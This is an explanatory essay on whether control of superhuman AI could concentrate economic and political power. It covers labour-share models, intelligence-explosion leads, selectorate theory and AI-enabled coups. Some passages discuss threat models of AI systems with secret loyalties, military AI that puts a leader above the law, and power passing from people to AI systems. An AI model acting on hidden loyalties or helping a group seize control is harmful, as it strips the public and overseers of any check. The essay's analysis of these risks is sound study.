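# Could control of advanced AI concentrate power, and would the need for human customers prevent it?

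## What does it mean to control advanced AI, and on whom do the powerful depend today?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people need intelligence, such as writing, planning and research. The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most work. If they succeed, whoever decides what those systems do could command more labour than any employer or government has ever hired, without having to persuade anyone to take the job. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how states, firms and laws should steer AI, call this danger power concentration. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has also voiced a fear that too few people could end up controlling AI, as Wheatley reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

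Sceptics of the idea that advanced AI could concentrate power often argue that the owners of machines will still need customers who can afford what the machines make, and that no single person can run everything. Both arguments hold only if the powerful continue to depend on other people.

### Power, control and concentration

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone within a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this for AI by defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, despite other people's resistance if necessary. Weber's definition requires at least two people, one of whom might resist. Under the newer one, someone who can build a power station or an army with machines alone has power even before anybody objects. Much of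 the argument about AI concerns that kind of ability.

A controller is the person or small group whose instructions an AI system follows when instructions conflict. Using a system gives a person much less control. A customer who asks a chatbot for help with a tax return directs it for a few minutes, but the company that trained it has set rules that override the customer's request, and a government may be able to override the company. Ownership does not guarantee control either, since shareholders can own a firm outright and have no way of instructing its models.

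Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including running organisations and doing research. A system that is better than every living mathematician but cannot manage a warehouse is not superhuman in this sense.

Extreme power concentration is a state in which a very small group makes the important decisions about the future and nobody else can check it. Stead and Hobbs's own definition requires that AI enable an actor to acquire power, that the actor use that power to disempower most people, and that the disempowerment become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A monopoly that a court can still break up does not meet the last requirement, and a coup in a single country may not either. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that no institution today makes all the important decisions, not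 even the most powerful government, so a group that seized one institution might still be far from extreme power concentration.

The two definitions differ on whether a benevolent ruler counts. Stead and Hobbs require that the powerful have severely disempowered people. The definition used here depends only on who decides and who can stop them, so it includes a group that keeps everyone else rich. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously. AI might produce so much wealth that most people live better than the very richest do today, yet have no say in how the world is run. An argument that owners will keep the public comfortable therefore does not show that the public will keep any power.

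*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post for the newsletter of the research group Forethought, gives a rough estimate of about 23% for the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. It combines gut judgments with a simple model that is also based on gut judgments, and the ranges around it are wide. It shows that someone who has worked through the routes to this outcome in detail considers it a real possibility, but it is weak evidence for anything beyond that.

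Power could also pass entirely from people to AI systems. These systems, perhaps a great many of them with different aims, would then make the decisions, and people would have lost power without any person gaining it. 80,000 Hours separates this from concentration of power among a few people for clarity, but concedes that there is no clean line between the two and that many scenarios would contain some of both. For example, a head of government might approve whatever AI advisers recommend, at first after reading the reasons and later without reading them. That person would still hold office, but the AI advisers would in effect be making the decisions.

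Most arguments about AI concentrating power rest on the large assumption that AI does what its controller intends. If it doesn't, a would-be ruler may end up with no power. That risk could discourage an attempt, because people who seek power may hesitate to rely on AI that might turn on them, as 80,000 Hours notes.

### How dispersed power is now

As a baseline, 80,000 Hours says that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. The country figure is slightly too low for the United States. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in October, puts US output in 2026 at $32.64 trillion, or about 25.5% of a world total slightly above $128 trillion. China, at $21.55 trillion, has about 17%.

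Those sums use market exchange rates. The order changes under purchasing power parity, which corrects for a dollar buying more in some countries than in others. On that measure, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts China at 19.6% of world output in 2025 and the United States at 14.6%, with no country near a quarter. Market rates are probably the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as chips, and purchasing power parity to how many soldiers or engineers it can pay at home.

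80,000 Hours divided Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by world output of $110 trillion to get 0.6%. Amazon has since become the largest company by revenue, with more than $700 billion in 2025 according to the business magazine Fortune (2026). World output that year was about $118 trillion in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so the largest company's share is still roughly 0.6%. This overstates Amazon's share, because revenue includes the cost of everything a firm buys from its suppliers, while world output counts only the value that each firm adds.

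Together, the world's 500 largest companies took in $43.1 trillion in 2025, which Fortune (2026) puts at more than a third of world output. But they are separate firms, many of them rivals, and they needed 70.2 million employees to earn it, about as many people as live in the United Kingdom.

Shares of output don't show how decisions are made inside a country. 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections, and more than two billion in electoral democracies. So political power is already much more concentrated than the economic figures suggest, though it is divided among many governments.

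Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that 32 countries now account for 95% of global growth, down from the 54 the IMF counted in April. This is weak evidence about AI, because the IMF attributes the change to a war that has disrupted oil and gas supplies as well as to demand for AI, and half a year of growth does little to change the overall distribution of wealth.

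The AI industry is much more concentrated than the world economy. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run come from China and are some months behind. Leading models now work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps and using a computer as a person would, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. But they still fail at much of the open-ended work that a competent professional can manage. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so a controller may already have better AI than any customer can buy.

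A few companies dominate the hardware too. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. But these companies operate at different stages of production. Nvidia designs chips and relies on TSMC to make them, while the cloud companies buy the chips and rent out much of the capacity. Each can obstruct the others, which for now makes it harder for any one of them to control the whole chain.

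### Four groups that owners and rulers need

Leverage is the ability to harm someone by withholding what they need. Ordinary people have had a good deal of leverage because they work, buy things and pay taxes, and because some of them carry out orders as soldiers and officials. Brackwater, an invented company that makes washing machines, illustrates how each of these roles gives people leverage. Its founder owns most of the shares and employs 40,000 people.

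If those 40,000 stay at home, Brackwater makes nothing. Large undertakings have always depended on their workers in this way. According to figures that 80,000 Hours cites, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. An employer that needs so many people also needs them to believe that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

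Brackwater depends more loosely on its customers. No single household can hurt the company, but it will fail if enough of them switch to a rival or run out of money. Either loss does the founder the same harm, but households have leverage only if they can afford to buy, because they can then set terms for doing so.

Governments depend on taxes, which gives them a selfish reason to look after the public. 80,000 Hours points out that happier and healthier people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Even a government with no interest in its citizens' welfare would want schools and hospitals, because it taxes what the pupils and patients go on to earn.

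The founder of Brackwater depends on soldiers and officials indirectly, through the police who protect the factory and the courts that enforce its contracts, while rulers depend on them directly. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have had to rely on a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might mount a challenge or a coup, and that company leaders have similarly had to keep the support of boards and senior executives. The law gives people a vote, but the result of an election takes effect only if officials count the votes honestly and armed men respect the result.

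As the AI improves, it first takes over Brackwater's accounts and motor design. The company needs fewer office staff, while the factory workers keep their jobs. The remaining workers might gain for a time. 80,000 Hours allows that tasks only people can do could become the bottleneck in production and so be better paid, as has happened with earlier machines. That stage ends when robots improve. At full automation, when machines can do every job at lower cost than people, the founder no longer needs workers.

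As people lose their role as workers, their other roles weaken too, because mostly the same people fill them. Most households pay for what they buy with wages, which are also a large part of what governments tax. If every employer follows Brackwater, households can keep buying only with income from property or money that somebody gives them. The government comes to depend on AI companies for revenue, and 80,000 Hours argues that once those companies supply the vast majority of it, the government loses its selfish reason to serve everyone else.

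Dependence on soldiers and officials differs from the other kinds because ending it takes a political decision. Falling costs can leave a factory without workers even if nobody planned it, but a state has to decide to hand its weapons and law enforcement to machines. Rivalry with other states might push it to do so. Stead and Hobbs raise the possibility that AI could undermine the leverage people have through their labour, their market power, their part in the armed forces and their cooperation in government, but their conceptual framework gives no evidence on how fast or in what order this would happen. The Brackwater case suggests that workers lose their leverage first and that the people who carry weapons could keep theirs longest.

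### Two reasons to expect restraint

The first argument that the powerful would be restrained rests on their need for customers. Suppose that Brackwater and every other employer dismiss all their workers and nothing replaces the lost wages. Washing machines pile up in the warehouse because nobody can pay for them. Shares in a company are worth what investors expect it to earn, and a company without customers earns nothing, so the founder's fortune disappears along with the workers' wages. An owner who understands this has a selfish reason to keep purchasing power widely spread. Purchasing power is what people can buy with their income and wealth, whether these come from work, ownership or transfers. The argument appeals largely because it requires neither goodwill from the owner nor a new law, but it does assume that the owner will keep wanting money from the public.

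The second claim is that a society of billions is too large for one mind to direct, so some power will always go to the people in between. A ruler who insisted on settling every hospital budget, border dispute and building permit would have a fraction of a second for each and would understand almost none of them, so rulers have to delegate. Delegates know things the ruler does not, and they have interests of their own. They can slant a report, delay an order or join a plot, and a ruler who wants their cooperation has to give them something for it. This is hard to fault as an account of rule through human staff, but it becomes doubtful if the delegates are AI systems that want nothing for themselves. Stead and Hobbs have this possibility in mind when they write of "unitary leadership", in which a head of state or company no longer needs a coalition because loyal machines carry out the leader's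 will directly.

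## How could control of superhuman AI make one group economically dominant?

Full automation would free the founder of Brackwater from needing workers, but it would also free every other owner. A world of many owners with automated factories could be extremely unequal without any one group being dominant. For one group to dominate, income would have to shift from workers to owners, and then one group of owners would have to become much richer than the rest.

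### Income moves from work to ownership

Capital is the stock of things people have built to produce other things, such as factories, data centres and software, together with the money that can buy them. So far it has been a poor substitute for talent. Brackwater's founder can order another identical metal press, but another brilliant motor designer is much harder to hire, because few exist, outsiders struggle to recognise them, and the best may care more about their own projects than about a large salary. People with talent but no money have therefore had something to sell that the rich could not get any other way.

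An AI that does a designer's job is software, so once one copy works, anyone who has permission to run it and can pay for the chips can run a thousand. If AI can do nearly every job this way, owners of capital can buy any kind of work directly and spend this year's profits on next year's AI workforce. People who start without capital would lose the usual way of acquiring it, which is saving from their wages.

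Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what would then happen to pay. Restrepo, an economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means that computers can do every economically valuable kind of work if they have enough computing power, or compute. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. People and machines can both supply each kind of work:

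X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of work done, L is human labour, Q is the compute used for the task, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. Because the labour and compute terms add, no employer will pay a person more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If the compute for an hour of motor design rents for $30, a human designer can earn at most $30 for that hour, however rich the economy becomes.

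Some work is a bottleneck: growth stalls without more of it. Restrepo's examples include energy, logistics and science. Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside them. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows, and some of it may remain entirely in human hands. That doesn't protect wages, because employers leave such work to people only while people cost less than the compute that could do it.

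Output then grows with compute while wages stop growing. Suppose wages and the income of machine owners both start at $50 trillion a year. If compute grows tenfold and wages stay at their ceiling, the owners receive $500 trillion and the labour share falls from 50% to about 9%. After a hundredfold increase, the labour share is about 1%, and in the long run it approaches zero.

Restrepo proves that in this model, wages as a whole end up at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. The proof fails if the zone has to compete with the machine economy for land or energy, although Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of both. The proof also covers only workers as a group. A particular trade can suddenly lose much of its pay when machines learn the last task that kept its skills scarce. In this model, then, people may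 be no poorer than today but own a shrinking share of the economy.

How soon this would happen depends on how fast companies build chips. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to match eight billion brains. This estimate is rough because the figure for world compute dates from 2023 and software may do a job with far less compute than the brain of the person who does it now. But it shows why wages would not become negligible as soon as AGI arrived.

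### Would people keep paying for human work?

Some customers care who does the work. Part of what people want from a concert is that other people perform it, even if a robot could play every note as well. The economist Philip Trammell calls such goods "human-intrinsic" in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) and asks whether they could keep the labour share up. His opening example suggests that they could. Suppose that a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human-made goods L is

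10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one, so this person doesn't especially value human work. But the number of machines grows while the number of people stays fixed. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect the value of one more unit, human-made goods account for 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Someone with a warehouse full of appliances gains almost nothing from another one but still values a concert as much as before.

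Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to head towards zero, mainly because the example leaves out invention. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who ignored invention could have predicted that people would get their fill of horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their income on singers, but inventors came up with new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today as companies brought out new drinks. AI that can do research would be very good at finding new things for machines to make.

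Other things besides human labour will also stay scarce. Land, minerals and patented goods may take a growing share of spending, and so may weapons and lawyers, whose value depends on having more of them than an opponent has. Human company also takes time that people could spend on whatever machines can offer, so they might turn down a concert by human performers even if it were free.

These are mostly analogies, and Trammell describes them as arguments of varying rigour. He grants that people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs that play it better, and no new drink has had to compete with that sort of preference. But whether the labour share reaches zero may matter less for the distribution of power than for economic theory. Trammell points out that if the share settled below 5%, or stayed higher only because of a few star entertainers, most people would be in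 nearly the same position as if it had reached zero. Wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation now come to less than 0.6% of US output, so these industries would have to grow enormously to replace what other workers earn.

### Has AI already lowered the labour share?

The US labour share has fallen over recent decades, starting well before today's AI. Trammell describes research by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. That should have raised the labour share as the country grew richer, but the share fell because businesses kept finding new uses for capital. A further fall would be in the direction that Restrepo's model predicts, but it could equally be a continuation of the old trend.

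Layoffs caused by AI would have to number in the millions to change labour's share of national income much. US employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls. If AI put 200,000 of them out of work, and each had earned twice the average and never worked again, the lost pay would be little more than 0.1% of national income. AI could have larger effects through jobs that companies never create or through chip makers' profits, but those are much harder to measure.

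In an earlier essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a collapse in labour's share of income would probably make the future extremely unequal. But this collapse would not by itself put one group ahead of all the others, because tens of millions of people own shares through their pensions and would also gain, though much less than billionaires.

### A few months' lead can become a large one

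One owner could get far ahead of the others if AI took over the research that improves AI. Better systems would then produce still better ones, and progress might accelerate in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. During such a period, an owner only a short time ahead of its rivals could have much more capable AI.

Suppose two companies follow the same path and one is three months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is 19% more capable than the follower's. If it doubles every six months, the advantage is 41%. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable.

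If progress levels off, the follower catches up three months later. Such a lead therefore gives a company lasting dominance only if the company uses it to secure a more durable advantage, for example by buying up the supply of chips before its rival can.

Cotra (2026), who forecasts AI progress, notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. Cotra sees "a good chance" that if a company has a lead of that size at about the time AI matches human researchers at AI research, it would soon have systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Other people's AI might then be useless as a defence against those systems. The company could sell its best system and make everyone depend on it, or keep the system for its own use. Cotra stresses that all this depends on how fast AI progress becomes,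 which the essay doesn't try to establish.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates whether AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows hundreds of times faster. The paper calculates that research effort would have to rise about a thousandfold over the decade, then raises this to ten thousandfold because researchers also need laboratories and have to wait for experiments. If current trends continue after AI reaches human level, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research capability to grow at least ten-billion-fold over the decade, far more than needed.

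MacAskill and Moorhouse's margin depends on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If most of the remaining experiments have to run one after another, a huge research force will spend much of its time waiting. In one such case, which they credit to Trammell, ten million times as many researchers would speed up progress only about thirteenfold. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find would reduce the speedup further. They concede that on these assumptions the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

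Restrepo also extends his model to science and finds faster growth but not explosive growth. Output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 3.1, an estimate for the whole economy that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, output would grow about a third faster than compute. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. If AI also designed the chips and ran the factories that make them, compute would grow faster and faster, and this result would no longer hold.

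### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, using unpublished performance data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

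The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included in the trend. Results on tasks with clear answers are also weak evidence about messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't check the central claim.

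Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that method. METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed more to the acceleration of late 2025.

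If METR's central estimate is right, the effect on a lead is still small. In the example of the two companies, doubling the pace raises the leader's advantage from 19% to 41%. Cotra's scenario would need progress to become many times faster still. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

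### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A group with much better AI might come to dominate the economy by growing faster than everyone else, without taking anything from anyone. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output, about $1.3 trillion a year, which is more than any company takes in today. If the group's output doubles every year while everyone else's grows by 3%, it passes half of world output in about 7 years and 99% in about 14.

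The group starts with 1 unit of output and the rest of the world with 99. Each year the ratio of the group's output to the rest of the world's rises by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94. At that rate, the group catches up with everyone else combined in 6.9 years and produces 99 times as much as they do after another 6.9.

By then the rest of the world would be about 50% richer than at the start, but its share of the total would be smaller. Neither a rule against theft or conquest nor a promise to leave everybody better off would prevent this.

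What matters is the difference between the two growth rates, and how long it lasts:

| Group's growth per year | Growth elsewhere per year | Years until the group has half | Years until it has 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 7 | 14 |
| 100% | 50% | 16 | 32 |
| 100% | 90% | 90 | 179 |
| 30% | 3% | 20 | 39 |
| 10% | 3% | 70 | 140 |

If the doubling stops after three years, the group has only about 7% of world output. If two rival groups both double every year from the same starting point, they end up with half each, so each can still check the other.

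Nothing as large as 1% of the world economy has ever doubled every year for long, and human labour has always limited growth of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such growth could happen once robots can do nearly all skilled physical work, because the robots could mine materials, build factories and assemble more robots. They think output might double every few years, or even every few months, until natural resources run short, based on how fast existing factories can produce goods and robots. They expect growth to start slowly, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

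AI companies are already growing faster than the group in the example, but from a tiny base. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's 2025 revenue was still only about 0.01% of world output. Online software sales are also much easier to expand than mines and power stations. By year 14, the group in the example would be producing more than 160 times today's world output, and most of that could be software only if people or other machines had a use for it.

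Organisations may also slow the growth. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can adapt to it, even if its capabilities improve much faster. If they are right, annual growth of 10% or 30% is a better guess than 100%, and dominance would take decades, giving rivals and governments time to react. Their argument applies most strongly to existing organisations, which have to retrain staff and rewrite procedures. A company run by AI from the start would have less to change, but it would still have to wait for planning permission and a grid connection.

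### Can followers keep up?

The 3% figure for everyone else assumes that the group's advantage doesn't spread. Legal scholars and economists disagree about whether it would. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI's structure encourages monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. Railways are the standard example, since a second track between the same towns costs as much as the first and serves nobody new. AI looks similar, because training a leading model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe competition among the leading firms as fierce, but they also find economies of scale that may tip the market towards a few firms. They warn that market concentration could turn into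 an unprecedented accumulation of power.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that catching up with a leading AI model costs far less than building it first. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made this possible. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. They add that the first railway companies would soon have faced competitors if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century.

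Each further improvement also takes a much larger increase in compute than the one before. A follower can therefore get most of the way to the leader's performance for a small fraction of the cost. According to Goldstein and Salib, a large user base doesn't keep competitors out either. Companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on good problems than on many customers, so the most popular company doesn't automatically get the best model.

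Prices have fallen, which fits this account. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 for a million units of input text to its best public model in January 2025, and $1.25 for a better one in August. In a scenario they sketch, this competition continues, world output reaches $672 trillion in 2045, and four AI companies take in $10 trillion each. With margins of only 1%, each company makes $100 billion in profit, about as much as the most successful technology companies make now. Most of the gains go to other people. A company in that position could not double its output every year from its own earnings, because it would have almost nothing left to reinvest.

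This is a strong argument against expecting the sale of AI models to make one company dominant, and the market in December 2026 supports it, with open models some months behind the best public ones. The argument is much weaker against the scenario Cotra describes. A six-month lag is a small disadvantage when models improve slowly but a large one when they improve eightfold in three months. Falling prices also restrain a company only if it sells access to its best model, and cheap copies help a rival only if it has the chips to run them in large numbers.

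Two years of fierce competition are good evidence about an industry in which people do most of the research, but weaker evidence about one in which AI does. Goldstein and Salib themselves, writing with Arbel in *How to Count AIs* (2026), see "a good chance" that, as things stand, the returns from automating work will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology, though they note that this is not guaranteed.

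### Scarce supplies and the need to trade

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument, and accept that those markets look more concentrated than the market for models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, measures concentration on an index that reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. The use of AI models scores about 1,150, cloud computing 1,410, memory 4,174, chip packaging 8,100, and the metal gallium 9,804. Lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, scores 10,000.

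The low score for models reflects how customers divide their use among the products on sale, so it doesn't account for a much better model that a company has kept to itself. The high scores further up the supply chain show where a fast-growing group would face bottlenecks. The group could double its computing power every year only if the makers of lithography machines, memory and packaging expanded just as quickly, and any of them could raise its prices or refuse to sell. China is the main supplier of gallium and has already restricted exports of it.

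Such scarcity limits the leader but doesn't necessarily spread wealth widely. If AI labour became cheap while lithography machines stayed scarce, much of the income would go to their makers. Owners of land and minerals could also receive a rising share of the economy's income once machines can produce nearly everything else.

The leader's need to trade also makes it less likely that everyone else grows at only 3% a year. If the leader doubles its purchases of chips, copper and electricity every year, its suppliers will grow quickly too. As long as it depends on them, the second row of the table, in which the rest of the world grows by 50% a year, may be more accurate than the first. Superhuman AI could reduce that dependence by finding substitutes for scarce materials and working out how to make the machines that the leader now has to buy. But experts have spent decades refining chipmaking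 equipment, so even very capable AI might need years of trial and error to match it.

Even after the group can produce everything for itself, outsiders could still sell to it, much as a small country can trade with a large one that makes all the same goods. Restrepo notes that in such cases the large economy's costs set the prices. The group would pay outsiders no more than it would cost to do the work with its own machines, and it could do without their work. It would still need land for its mines, factories and power stations, and nearly all usable land lies within a state that can tax, regulate or seize them.

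## How could control of AI become political power?

The owner of an AI workforce can turn wealth into political power only by influencing, replacing or ignoring the leaders who run the state. Those leaders depend on other people to carry out their decisions, and political scientists have long studied what leaders must do to keep that support.

### Why rulers have needed cooperation

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the influential selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a recognised say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. It may be close to half the voters in a democracy,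 or a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

The size of the coalition affects how a leader spends money. Suppose the ruler of 20 million people has $10 billion a year to spend. That is $10 million each for a coalition of 1,000, but only $1,000 each for a coalition of 10 million. If the same money could pay for clinics worth $2,000 to every citizen, a ruler with the large coalition should build the clinics, while a ruler with the small one should pay off its members. On this account, democratic leaders provide public services because they need too many supporters to bribe them one by one.

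A supporter's loyalty depends on how easily the ruler can replace them. If the ruler picks 1,000 supporters from a selectorate (the pool of potential supporters) of a million, an officer who helps a challenger win has roughly a one in a thousand chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. Because of that risk, the officer will stay loyal for less than the full $10 million, and the ruler can keep the rest. If the coalition is half the selectorate, a defector has an even chance of a place in the next one, so the ruler has to do more to keep supporters.

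Researchers dispute whether the data support this. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the book's statistics had not properly separated the size of the coalition from other features of democracy, and that its main results disappeared once they corrected this. Morrow and his co-authors replied with new tests that they said supported the theory. The theory is safer to use as an account of incentives than as a way to predict how much a given ruler will spend on clinics.

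Supporters can also refuse an order. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In December 2024, the South Korean president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers still got in and voted down the decree within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the lawmakers' success partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

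### When machines do the supporters' work

Rulers often depend most on the people best placed to overthrow them. A general who can win a war, for example, can also lead a coup. Gunitsky (2026), who writes on autocracy, explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that dictators have therefore tended to promote loyal mediocrities and put up with the bad government that results. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that dictators could escape this trade-off by using AI to watch officials more closely than human informants do, or to replace them.

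Some governments have started down both paths. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The head of the Russian network RT has said that some of its news anchors don't exist, and that she approves of the fact that police won't search their homes. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. These last two are ambitions, and even a government that has automated routine work such as licensing is still a long way from automating its army.

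In selectorate theory, replacing supporters with machines shrinks the winning coalition. If machines take over the work of 900 of the 1,000 officers, the ruler can pay the remaining 100 ten times as much, or keep the savings. If machines do all the work, the ruler has no supporters left to satisfy. The data used to test the theory don't cover that case, because every ruler in them had human supporters.

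Gunitsky doubts that dictators will get so far. Officials can resist. In China, local governments began rolling back Zero Trust in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. AI systems also need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and a ruler can't judge whether those engineers are doing the work honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and eventually auctioned off the empire. Russia exempted IT workers when it mobilised men to fight in Ukraine in 2022, which suggests it recognised its dependence on such people.

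Selectorate theory helps explain why these engineers might be hard to keep loyal, and why a smaller coalition could therefore be more dangerous to the ruler. Suppose the ruler needs 100 engineers and only 200 people in the country can do the job. An engineer who joins a plot then has about an even chance of working for the next ruler, compared with one in a thousand for the officer.

Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. Gunitsky points out that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre central to the Emirates' plans. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic complied by shutting them off for every customer until the government lifted the order on June 30. A ruler who had replaced half the civil service with such models would suddenly have been left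 without them.

All this is persuasive about the AI of 2026, but less so about superhuman AI, which by definition could also do the engineers' jobs. Gunitsky assumes that AI will need human staff for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent researcher who expects it to become fully autonomous soon. If that researcher is right, a ruler might depend on a few hundred specialists for some years and then on nobody. The specialists would have great leverage during those years, but only if they foresaw their replacement and were willing to use that leverage.

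### Seizing an institution

An 80,000 Hours profile describes three routes from a large AI workforce to political power. The people who control the workforce could seize existing institutions, become rich enough to bypass them, or interfere with the public's ability to understand what is happening. Experts consulted for the profile disagreed about which route matters most. 80,000 Hours worries most that the routes would reinforce one another, since a group that seizes a government can more easily enrich itself and control what people hear.

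Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Elsewhere, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, but only because the plotters persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI better than the top human experts at strategy, weapons development and cyberattack would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors: AI loyal to a single leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

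A head of state could insist that military AI put the leader's orders above the law. Soldiers swear loyalty to a constitution or a country, and some act on that oath, but an autonomous weapon will do whatever its developers trained it to do and its command system allows. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about replacing soldiers entirely, but think fear of falling behind a rival could rush them. Even if the army stayed human, loyal AI in the civil service could help a leader watch opponents, censor the press and remove one check after another.

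Such a regime could also be very hard to remove. If machines can do everyone's job, a general strike would do the ruler little harm, and the ruler could discard even the people who supported the coup. A dictator's death has often given a country a chance to change course, but 80,000 Hours points out that AI systems could keep enforcing a dead leader's wishes indefinitely.

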